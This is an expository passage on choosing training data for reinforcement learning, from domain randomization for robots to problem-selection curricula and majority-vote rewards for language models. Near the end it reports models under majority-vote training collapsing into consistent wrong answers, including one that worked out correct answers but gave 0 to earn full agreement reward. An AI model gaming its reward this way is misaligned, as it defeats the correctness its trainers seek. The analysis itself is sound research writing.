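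If the budget cannot cover the floor, the team must accept a larger minimum cluster size or buy more labels, because weighting cannot replace missing observations. Once a random label exposes a confident error, labelling similar inputs is usually a better use of the next labels than raising the floor for the whole pool.

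## Choosing the simulated worlds a robot or agent trains in

A team that trains a robot in simulation has to build the pool of worlds its curriculum selects from, whereas a team that labels data picks from inputs that already exist. The curriculum can undersample some of the simulated worlds, much as a labelling curriculum undersamples part of its pool. It can also skew the robot's estimate of how common a hidden condition is, and it can never select a feature that the simulator lacks.

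### A new world for every attempt

Domain randomization changes the simulated world at the start of every episode (one attempt at the task). For a robot arm that pushes a box to a mark on a table, engineers might vary three parameters.

| Parameter (invented values) | Range | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the box | 0.2–1.0 kg | 0.31 kg | 0.88 kg | 0.54 kg |
| Friction coefficient of the table | 0.1–0.7 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
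| Brightness of the light | 30–100% | 45% | 90% | 70% |

A robot trained in simulation should learn to ignore the lighting. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) measured the effect of varying the lighting, materials and camera positions in the simulated images used to train a vision network that estimates a cube's orientation. Without this variation, the network had an error of 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

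Mass and friction affect how a robot should push a box, but camera images don't show them. A policy with a memory can infer them from how the box moves. OpenAI's simulated hand improved in this way within a single episode, taking about 5.6 seconds to flip a cube the first time and about 4 seconds after some practice.

### What uniform sampling costs

The simplest selection rule draws every parameter uniformly from a fixed range, so it covers the whole range evenly. But hard worlds can be very rare. If a world is hard only when every parameter lies in the lower half of its range, hard worlds make up 25% of all worlds with two parameters and only 0.4% with eight.

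The result also depends heavily on the range. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated point to move to a goal on a plane. Their method prepares a policy to adapt to each new goal after one training step. They drew the goals uniformly from a square around the starting point and made five runs for each size of square. All five runs converged when the coordinates went up to 0.5, but only three did at 0.3, two at 1 and one at 2.

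### Searching for worlds where behaviour changes

*Active Domain Randomization* replaces uniform sampling with a learned search within the same ranges. Its uncertainty signal is how easily a classifier can distinguish the robot's movements in a varied world from those in a reference world with default settings. Each round has five steps.

1. Ten or fifteen samplers, which are small learned policies, propose parameter values.
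2. The robot's policy tries the task in each proposed world and in the reference world.
3. The classifier, or discriminator, estimates which kind of world each recording came from.
4. Each sampler gets the reward log D, where D is the probability that the discriminator gives to the varied world. The reward is −0.11 if D is 0.9 and −0.69 if D is 0.5. Another term pushes the samplers apart so that they don't all propose the same world.
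5. The robot's policy trains on the varied worlds.

Once the policy has learned to cope with a world, its movements there resemble those in the reference world, so the samplers' reward falls and they move elsewhere. In a simulated moon landing, only the strength of the main engine varied, from 8 to 20 with a default of 13. The samplers drew almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until about step 800,000, and after that on weak ones. The resulting policy landed well at nearly all strengths, while the policy from uniform sampling failed with weak engines. A policy trained only on hand-picked strengths from 8 to 11 also did well over the whole range, so in this task practice on hard worlds carried over to easy ones.

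In another test, an arm pushed a puck. Training covered friction and damping between 67% and 100% of their defaults, and testing used lower values, at which the puck slides further. Policies trained with the directed search beat those trained with uniform sampling in all but one test region, and the uniform policies lost some of the skill they had gained early in training. On two tasks with real robot arms, each method had 125 trials per setting, and the directed policies did as well as the uniform ones or better, with less variation.

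The search can also become fixed on worlds where the agent learns nothing useful. When the engine range started at 6 instead of 8, the samplers concentrated on engines too weak to prevent a crash, and the lander learned a useless policy. Karamcheti and colleagues' unlearnable questions used up a labelling budget in much the same way. *Active Domain Randomization* notes that engineers can at least use such a lopsided distribution to identify the faulty part of the range before they try the policy on a robot.

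Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, found that the original method's results varied more between random seeds than their version's on a simulated reaching task. Their version uses two copies of the agent, Alice and Bob. Alice reaches a goal in the reference world in time t_A, and Bob then needs time t_B to reach it in a varied world. The samplers get a reward proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A). When the range included physically unstable worlds, this version avoided them, while uniform sampling kept drawing them. The formula alone doesn't explain this, because the samplers get the largest reward for a world in which Bob never reaches the goal.

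The benefit of a directed search also depends on the task. When Mehta and colleagues adapted the search to their moving point, the policy reached many more goals inside and outside the training square. On a similar task with a simulated ant, the directed and uniform policies did about equally well.

The discriminator's signal is an imperfect guide to errors. A policy that correctly pushes a heavy box harder than a light one still moves differently in the two worlds. And if the policy makes the same mistake in both, the discriminator may detect no difference, just as an ensemble shows no disagreement about an error that all its members share.

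### Widening the ranges as performance improves

OpenAI trained its robot hand in simulated worlds with varying physical parameters. Each parameter started at a single value that engineers had calibrated on the real robot, and an algorithm then repeatedly widened its range.

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the upper or lower limit of its current range. Draw all the others from their ranges.
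2. Run the policy and store its performance under that limit.
3. When enough results have accumulated for the limit, average them.
4. Move the limit outwards by a fixed step if the average reaches a high threshold, and inwards if it falls to a low one.

Other episodes drew every parameter from its current range. To measure the total amount of variation, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* uses the entropy per parameter, which for d uniform ranges is the average logarithm of their widths:

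H = (1/d) Σ log(high_i − low_i)

An increase of 0.47 means that the ranges are e^0.47, or 1.6, times as wide on geometric average.

The researchers first tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to up to 50 target orientations in a row. They ran each policy 500 times in simulation and 10 times on the real hand.

| Training worlds | Entropy per parameter | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
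|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The policies in the top two rows can be compared fairly because they differed only in their training worlds. In simulation the policy with hand-set ranges looked slightly better, but the simulated test drew its worlds from very similar hand-set ranges, so it could not measure how the policy handled conditions it had never practised. Hand-set ranges were also fragile. An older policy trained on them averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after changes to the hardware and simulator.

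The gradual growth of the ranges mattered as well as their final width. New policies trained on fixed ranges from the start learned more slowly than the policy trained on growing ranges, and they took longer to learn when the fixed ranges were wider.

The Rubik's Cube test was a scramble of 43 moves. The policy trained longest completed the whole scramble in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. When two policies were trained for equal time, the one with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 moves and the one with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8, and neither ever got halfway. Most of the success on the cube therefore came with months of further training, during which the team also improved the simulator and the network.

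This method can widen a range even though the policy fails in part of it. Suppose the box from the first example is at its maximum mass, and the policy succeeds except when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range, so its average success is 90%. If the threshold is 80%, the algorithm raises the maximum mass, although the policy always fails with a heavy box on a slippery table. Ordinary episodes still sometimes include that combination, but the curriculum adds no extra practice on it.

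### Spreading the worlds as widely as success allows

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turn the choice of worlds into an optimization problem:

maximize H(ν) subject to G(π, ν) ≥ α

Here ν is the distribution of worlds, H is its entropy, and G is the probability that the policy π succeeds in a world drawn from ν. The method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied distribution in which the policy still succeeds with probability at least α. Another constraint limits how much the distribution can change in one update.

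Before changing the distribution, DORAEMON estimates how often the policy would succeed under the new one by applying importance weights to episodes it has already run. This requires no extra episodes. Suppose 20 of 100 past episodes had a slippery table and 80 had a rough one, and the policy succeeded in 8 and 72 of them, respectively. If the new distribution draws both kinds equally often, each slippery episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each rough one gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimated success rate is (8 × 2.5 + 72 × 0.625)/100, or 65%. This is above an α of 50%, so the change is allowed. If the policy's success rate later falls below α, the method first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate.

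The growth should stop before it reaches worlds that no policy can solve. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that has to balance on a slope. If its motor can push with at most half the force of gravity, the cart cannot hold its place on slopes steeper than 30°. DORAEMON learned to balance on all feasible slopes at every setting of α they tried, but with a lower α it spent more time on impossible ones.

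All the main experiments used α = 0.5. The policy can therefore fail in half of its training worlds and still satisfy the constraint, whether those worlds are impossible or are a cluster of solvable ones that it has failed to learn. Someone has to inspect the failures to find out which they are.

In six simulated tasks, DORAEMON did better than both automatic widening and uniform sampling over the full range. In two of the tasks, performance declined later in training, probably because the policy was training in worlds that were too hard. The researchers therefore kept the best policy from each run instead of the last one.

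They then had a real robot arm push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. The simulator varied 17 parameters, 14 of which described damping and friction in the arm's joints. One competing method, LSDR, shifts its training distribution to improve average performance over a fixed reference range.

| Training worlds | Success in the widest simulated range | Success on the real arm (30 trials) |
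|---|---|---|
| One fixed world | 15% | 13% |
| Uniform over the full range | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic widening | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Uniform sampling did worse than no randomization. None of its ten policies learned anything useful, because the full range was too varied to start training on. DORAEMON's lead over automatic widening, 18 successes to 8, is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over LSDR, 18 to 14, could easily be.

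### Whether directed randomization transfers better

These experiments mostly favour directed rules, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Each comparison comes from the inventors of the winning method. The uniform rule's results also depend on the range it was given, and a narrower one might have done much better than 0% on the box task. Rankings also changed between laboratories. Automatic widening was far ahead of hand-set ranges in OpenAI's tests, but it did only slightly better than a single fixed world on Tiboni and colleagues' real arm. They suspect that it wastes data, since each result at a limit can change only one parameter's range. OpenAI had enough data to tolerate that waste, as its cube policy learned from about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

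These robot results date from 2019 to 2023, so they are better evidence of how the selection rules work than of what robots can do today.

A more recent system still uses gradual widening. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an industrial arm in simulation to join connectors, lift a cube and place a cube in a box, then moved the policies to a real arm without further training. Randomization starts only when the success rate in evaluation passes a threshold. The ranges then grow with the number of episodes T in proportion to 1 − λ^T. If λ were 0.99, they would reach 63% of their full width after 100 episodes and 95% after 300.

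The transfer cannot be credited to this schedule alone, because the system also combines colour with depth images and trains its vision network in a new way. The reasons Xu and colleagues give for their design suggest that large random variations can still make reinforcement learning diverge, and that a gap between simulated and real images persists even with photorealistic rendering.

### When a curriculum distorts beliefs about hidden facts

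A robot that trains mostly in buildings with locked doors may learn to fetch a key before trying the handle, even if most real doors are open. It has learned to handle both kinds of door, but it overestimates how many are locked. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. It is a form of sampling bias that affects something the agent cannot observe when it has to act, such as whether a door is locked.

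In the demonstration game, the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open a locked door each time, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is right in each level, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3 points and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is right in 70% of levels in the real distribution, but a curriculum might use a different share.

| Policy | Average reward if the apple is right 70% of the time | Average reward if it is right 85% of the time (invented) |
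|---|---|---|
| Always eat the apple | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| Always eat the banana | 3.0 | 1.5 |

An agent that trains on the 85% mix learns to eat apples and then earns 2.1 points in the real game, when it could have earned 3.0. Eating apples is the best choice only when the apple's share is above 10/13, or about 77%.

The curriculum in the experiment favoured levels with high estimated regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Once the agent had learned to choose bananas, its regret was highest in levels where the apple was right, so the curriculum selected more of those levels and the agent switched to apples. The share of apple levels swung back and forth, and the agent scored lower than one trained on levels drawn at random from the real distribution.

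Distorted frequencies do no harm if the agent can observe the fact in question. An agent that could see which fruit was right would eat it, however often each kind had occurred in training. (This assumes that training included both kinds.) When the evidence is incomplete, the agent has to combine it with how common each possibility is:

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

Here θ is the hidden fact and τ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. The curriculum changes P(θ). Suppose a car's wheels slip slightly on 90% of icy stretches of road and 10% of dry ones. If 5% of real stretches are icy, the probability of ice after a slip is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. An agent that has trained with ice on half of all stretches will behave as if that probability were 90%.

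The simplest correction is to let the curriculum control everything except the hidden fact, and to draw that fact from its real distribution. In the fruit game, the curriculum still chose the number of rooms, but the apple was the correct choice in 70% of levels. The agent learned to prefer bananas and solved more complex layouts than agents trained with the other methods. However, an agent trained this way gets little practice with rare conditions such as ice.

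Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps the practice and corrects the beliefs.

1. The curriculum picks a level from which the agent can learn a lot, such as a very icy track.
2. The agent drives on it, which produces a history τ.
3. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state and redraws the hidden ice with the probabilities that follow from τ and the real frequency of ice.
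4. The agent's action takes effect in the second simulator, and the policy learns from the reward and next state there.

The agent thus gets into the situations that icy tracks produce, but learns from the consequences its actions would have on average in the real world. Importance weights would also restore the real frequencies, but only by reducing the influence of the icy episodes that the curriculum chose for practice.

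The driving experiment used invisible black ice, which covered about 6% of the track on average in the real distribution. The table below gives the mean score over ten runs on Formula 1 tracks the agents had never seen.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
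| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did better on icy tracks without doing meaningfully worse on ordinary ones. The uncorrected curriculum did worst in every row of the results because it gave the agent too little practice on ice. It used estimated regret to measure what the agent could learn from a track. Estimated regret grows with the size of the rewards, and rewards are higher on dry tracks, so the curriculum selected dry tracks more often even though the agent was weakest on ice.

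The correction requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and an estimate of how often the hidden condition occurs in the real world. A team without that estimate has to collect real observations without using a curriculum to select them. Jiang and colleagues also assume that every condition the agent will meet has some chance of appearing in training. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis that includes this work, describes biased data as a drawback that comes with the benefits of such curricula.

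### Features that no simulated world contains

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car for which that assumption fails. The car learns to steer, turn and stop in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. When it meets an ambulance on a real road, it confidently drives on instead of pulling over.

Reweighting the simulated worlds would not help, because none of them contains an ambulance. Adding ambulances helps only if the agent can tell them apart from other traffic. If the agent represents an ambulance and a large white car in the same way, it has to treat them the same way, and training it on more ambulances might teach it to pull over for every large white car.

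Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot through this confusion. Let s_sim be a situation as the agent perceives it, π(s_sim) the action it has learned to take there, and A(s, a) a function that is 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real situation s and 0 if it is acceptable. Then s_sim is a blind spot if

A(s_real, π(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one real situation s_real that the agent perceives as s_sim.

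Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot by the feature the agent lacks. Unlike the definition used so far, theirs does not require a low uncertainty signal, and a situation counts even if the agent's action is right in 999 of the 1,000 real situations that look the same to it. The two definitions often cover the same errors. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* that an agent that lacks a feature also has misleading uncertainty estimates, so it makes these errors with high confidence.

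They propose learning where the blind spots are from the feedback of an oracle, meaning a person or a better-equipped system that perceives the missing feature.

1. The oracle judges the agent's actions in real situations or demonstrates the task itself.
2. An algorithm for unreliable labels estimates how far to trust the feedback and combines all the labels for each perceived situation.
3. A classifier learns to predict blind spots from the features that the agent does have. Because blind spots are rare, it trains on extra copies of them, and the researchers then adjust its threshold so that it doesn't flag too many situations.
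4. When the agent enters a situation that the classifier flags, it asks the oracle what to do.

A single "unacceptable" label proves that a situation is a blind spot, but some doubt remains however many "acceptable" labels it gets. If the agent's action is wrong in 10% of the real situations that look the same to it, ten random labels will all be "acceptable" 35% of the time. Demonstrations are even harder to interpret because the oracle may act differently from the agent when both actions are fine.

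The classifier can generalize only if blind spots correlate with something the agent perceives, because otherwise it has no pattern to learn. For example, an agent that doesn't recognise ambulances may still perceive that a vehicle is large and white.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games, with a second trained agent as the oracle. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The "real" version adds bad fruit, which the player should avoid but cannot distinguish from good fruit. In FlappyBird, a bird flies between pipes. The real version has copper pipes, and the bird should fly low near them but can't perceive what a pipe is made of.

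The next table shows how well the classifier found blind spots in Catcher among situations it had no feedback on. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. A strict oracle accepts only the best action, while a lenient one objects only to serious mistakes.

| Source of feedback | F1, strict oracle | F1, lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle judges the agent's action in random situations | 0.99 | 0.70 |
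| Agent plays and the oracle corrects it | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Oracle plays, then judges what the agent would have done | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Random situations gave by far the best results, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider them unrealistic because people naturally give feedback while someone is carrying out a task. Demonstrations did badly with a lenient oracle. A good player moves away from bad fruit early, so the demonstrations contain almost no examples of the dangerous moments just below the fruit that the agent will get itself into.

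This gap affected the agent's scores when it used the classifier in FlappyBird. With a lenient oracle, an agent that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored 13. After training on corrections, the agent asked 14% of the time and scored −125, more than halfway from −316 to 13. After training on demonstrations that the oracle had reviewed, it asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than with no classifier.

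In the 2020 article, imperfect demonstrations worked better than perfect ones because a less skilled player gets into a wider range of situations. Adding a few corrections to the demonstrations also improved the results.

These are small games with a simulated oracle, so they provide little evidence about how much feedback a real car would need. The agent can use the classifier to decide when to ask for help, and engineers can use it to see where to look for the missing feature. The classifier doesn't repair the policy, so engineers still have to identify the feature and add it to the agent's sensors or its description of the world.

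## Choosing problems for reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning of language models usually draws on a pool of problems with known final answers, such as mathematics questions. The uncertainty signal is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and uncertainty is highest when that share is near one half. Curricula that use this signal tend to skip problems the model always fails. How much that matters depends on whether attempts are scored against the right answers or by how often the model's answers agree with one another.

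### How a group of answers produces a signal

The standard method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Each of the model's G answers to a problem (the rollout group) gets a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with its group, using a formula that Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VCRL*, write as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

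A_i is the advantage of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In a zero-variance group, where all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

For a problem with success rate p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), and the probability of a zero-variance group is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

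| Success rate | Reward variance | Zero-variance groups, 8 answers | Zero-variance groups, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 17% | 3% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% |

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) also derives how strongly a problem changes the model on average. For a problem with success rate p, the size of the update is √(p(1 − p)) times a second factor, which measures how differently the right and wrong answers would change the model's parameters. The square root is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1%, a fifth as much. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the first factor is p(1 − p), which is about a twenty-fifth as large at 1% as at 50%. Because the second factor differs between problems, a success rate of 50% maximises an upper bound on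 the update, and a particular problem at 20% may still change the model more than one at 50%.

Hard problems rarely produce a learning signal, but the signal is strong when they do. A single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct.

### Curricula that aim for the middle

DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, discards every group in which all or none of the answers are right and samples more problems to fill the batch. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to learning at that step. But filtering them out takes extra computation, because the model has to answer a problem before the filter can reject it. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Kalman Meets Curriculum* that this kind of filtering can require up to seven times as many answers as standard GRPO, which would correspond to discarding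 six groups out of seven.

VCRL, the method of Jiang and colleagues, is stricter. It divides a group's reward variance by the largest possible value and keeps only problems above a threshold of 0.3 for the first 20 steps and 0.8 afterwards. If k of 16 answers are right, the ratio is k(16 − k)/64, so the later threshold keeps problems with 5 to 11 right answers. It rejects a problem with four right answers, although that group also carries a signal. VCRL fills the gaps in the batch from a memory of earlier high-variance problems.

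Goldilocks avoids generating answers to problems it will reject. A small language model, the selector, reads the text of eight randomly drawn problems and predicts the standard deviation of the rewards for each. The main model then works on the problem with the highest prediction, and the result helps train the selector. With probability 20%, the method instead picks one of the eight at random. Mahrooghi and colleagues warn that without this random share, the selector gets feedback only on problems it already rates highly, which can reinforce its mistakes. In their test, the 20% random share did not measurably reduce final accuracy, which was 44.6%, compared with 44.3% with no random share, 42.4% with a 50% share and 41.0% for standard GRPO.

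Zhu and colleagues also predict success rates, but they track how uncertain each prediction is. Every update of the model widens the uncertainty for all problems, and the selection rule uses the expected value of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For a problem with an estimated success rate of exactly 1%, this value is 0.01. If the problem goes unselected for so long that the standard deviation reaches 3 in the log-odds, the value rises to nearly 0.05, and the problem eventually returns to training. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the method needed 83% fewer answers than DAPO-style filtering and did equally well.

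### What the gains amount to

These curricula show clear gains in the papers that introduce them. On a pool of over three million mathematics problems, Goldilocks raised the accuracy of five models by 2.7 to 4.3 points and reached the final accuracy of standard GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. Results are less favourable in papers that propose competing methods. *Less Noise, More Voice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with DAPO, and *VI-CuRL* (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) compares its method with VCRL. Each row below gives average scores on one set of mathematics benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

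| Curriculum | Who ran the test | Model | Standard GRPO | With the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| DAPO | Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| VCRL | Jiang and colleagues (inventors) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 57.8 |
| VCRL | Cai and Sugiyama | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 37.2 |
| Goldilocks | Mahrooghi and colleagues (inventors) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.6 |

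In Cai and Sugiyama's tests, VCRL scored lower than training without a curriculum in four of five settings. DAPO also changes other parts of GRPO, so its results do not isolate the effect of the filter.

Favouring problems of medium difficulty can speed up early training without producing a better final model. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time and draws up to three quarters of each later batch from this store, starting with those closest to 50%. The model writes new answers each time. In three experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, this method wasted fewer groups of answers on problems the model always failed, and accuracy rose faster at first. Accuracy then levelled off, and the standard runs caught up. Two of the standard runs continued for longer and levelled off about two points higher.

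Baroian and Berger suspect that their settings reused a small number of problems too often. They also warn that, in general, a model trained only on problems of medium difficulty may forget how to solve easy ones and may never get far enough with hard ones to start learning from them. They ran each experiment only once, so a difference of two points could be due to chance.

They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did as well when trained on the same 32 problems at every step as when trained on the full set of 13,000. Earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 models improve even when the rewards are random. Gains on these models are therefore weak evidence about which problems a curriculum should choose. Goldilocks also improved models from two other families, OLMo and Phi, so this objection applies less to its results.

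### Problems the model always fails

With a reliable checker, the team can identify the problems the model never solves even if the curriculum skips them, because the training log records eight zeros for each. A filter like DAPO's skips both these problems and those the model always solves, so the team should count the two kinds separately.

A selection floor helps less here than it does in labelling. When a random draw picks a white dog for labelling, the annotator returns the label "dog", and the classifier can learn from it. But the model learns nothing from a randomly drawn problem if it fails all eight attempts, because the checker returns only zeros. At a success rate of 1%, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts contains a right answer. At 0.1%, about one in 125 does.

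One remedy is to show the model how to solve a few such problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step procedure.

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each problem and note when the first right one appears. "Frontier" problems need between 33 and 256 attempts, and "beyond" problems remain unsolved after 256.
2. Have a stronger model write out solutions to ten frontier problems and ten beyond problems, and train on these 20 solutions.
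3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulties that still includes enough solvable problems to give a signal.

The method repeats all three steps twice, measuring the difficulties again each time. Across five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. This measure counts lucky guesses, which are more likely on the two of the three benchmarks whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The method differs from ordinary training in both the use of the teacher's solutions and the choice of problems, so the gain cannot be attributed to the curriculum alone.

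Guo and colleagues argue that many failures come from a few distracting words in the problem. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the problem, they measure how much its probability differs between the current model and a fixed reference model. When the success rate on a problem is low, they delete the 1% to 5% of tokens with the largest differences and let the model try again. If it does better, its right answers replace some of the wrong ones in the group of answers to the original problem, so the model learns to solve the problem as written.

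Only about a fifth of problems improved after the deletion, and some of that could be luck. If a model solves a problem 3% of the time and has just failed it eight times, it has a 22% chance of getting at least one right answer in the next eight attempts, with nothing deleted. In a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues' method still beat GRPO given twice as many answers per problem, by 1.3 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and 4.6 on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model can therefore solve some of the problems that a filter discards as too hard.

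### When agreement replaces the checker

Many tasks have no checker, and a common substitute is the majority vote, which gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most frequent one in the group. Agreement among answers, which can serve as an uncertainty signal, then also determines which answers count as correct. The table shows how this changes what the model learns from a problem whose correct answer is 12.

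| Eight answers (invented) | With a checker | With a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12 eight times | No signal, counted as solved | No signal, counted as solved |
| 12 five times, 15 three times | Training favours 12 | Training favours 12 |
| 15 five times, 12 three times | Training favours 12 | Training favours 15 |
| 15 eight times | No signal, counted as failed | No signal, counted as solved |

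A filter that drops zero-variance groups removes the problem in the last row in both columns, but under the vote, nothing in the log distinguishes it from a problem the model has mastered.

Sampling more answers does not correct a majority vote when the model prefers the wrong answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the vote's errors into two kinds. Some arise because a small sample happens to favour the wrong answer, and these become rare as the sample grows. The others arise because the model itself prefers the wrong answer. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the vote picks the right answer in 32% of cases with 5 samples, 21% with 15 and about 5% with 65. Wang and colleagues' method trains more cautiously on problems with a close vote, and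 it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 settings. It cannot correct a decisive wrong majority, because that looks as reliable as a decisive right one.

The GRPO formula can strengthen a wrong majority answer. If a share f of the group gives the winning answer, each of those answers has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that this advantage is large when the winner has few votes. A wrong answer that wins with 3 votes out of 16 gets an advantage of 2.08. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes how the penalty for disagreeing grows when nearly all answers agree. If 15 answers out of 16 share the same mistake, the one right answer gets −3.87. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), continued training on a problem drives the probability of its majority answer to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

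Overall reward accuracy can hide cases where voting rewards a shared mistake. Suppose 5 of 16 answers share a mistake, 3 are right and the other 8 are wrong in different ways. The vote picks the shared mistake, but half the rewards are still correct because those 8 answers get zero. In an audit of a small model trained on mathematics problems, *TRUER* (2026) found that 82% of reward errors late in training were rewards for wrong answers.

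Two methods offer partial remedies. *What If Consensus Lies?* gives no positive reward when the answers are too dispersed, which helps only when the majority is weak. *JURY-RL* rewards the answer with the most votes only if it passes a formal proof check, which brings back a checker for problems that can be stated formally.

Some systems also let the model write its own problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, names SeRL as one that combines this with rewards from agreement. In such a system the vote supplies both the answer key and the estimate of difficulty. These uses conflict because problems with a split vote give the strongest signal but have the least reliable labels. The model's consistent errors are among the problems with a nearly unanimous vote, which have stable labels but give little signal. Self-written problems also share a weakness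 with simulated worlds, because the curriculum cannot select a kind of problem that the model never writes.

### When majority votes help and when they collapse

Cai and Sugiyama compared majority-vote rewards with rewards from a checker in five settings. They also tried the opposite of an uncertainty-directed curriculum, starting with the problems on which the model was most confident and gradually adding the rest. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-word probabilities were.

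| Model and task | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote, confident problems first | Checker, no curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 20.3 | 0.1 | 34.2 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 45.2 | 41.2 | 58.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 12.6 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 25.2 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general knowledge | 21.5 | 12.7 | 23.3 | 24.7 |

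The plain majority vote did as well as the checker on the largest model, but in three of the five settings it left the model worse than before training. The score of 0.1 is typical of a collapse in which the model learns to give consistent answers whether or not they are right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, late in training, worked out the right answers to a question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, then gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the reward jumps just as accuracy on other problems collapses, which happened after more than two passes through one set of 12,000 problems. A team without a checker should therefore treat a sudden rise in reward as a warning of collapse.

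The damage can be narrower than it appears from the scores. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that when majority-vote training collapsed on mathematics, the model's results on programming and general knowledge hardly changed. The model's reasoning was largely intact, and the errors were in the final answer box.

Starting with confident problems prevented the collapse in all five settings. Cai and Sugiyama attribute this to steadier updates. With a fifth of the problems selected, the variance of the updates was 20% to 45% lower than with all of them. They also prove that the training objective approaches the objective for the whole pool as more problems are selected. The proof holds even if confidence is a poor guide to correctness, but when a majority vote determines the rewards, the objective for the whole pool still rewards agreement rather than correctness. Problems on which the model is confidently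 wrong enter this curriculum first, and the average scores do not show what happens to them.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

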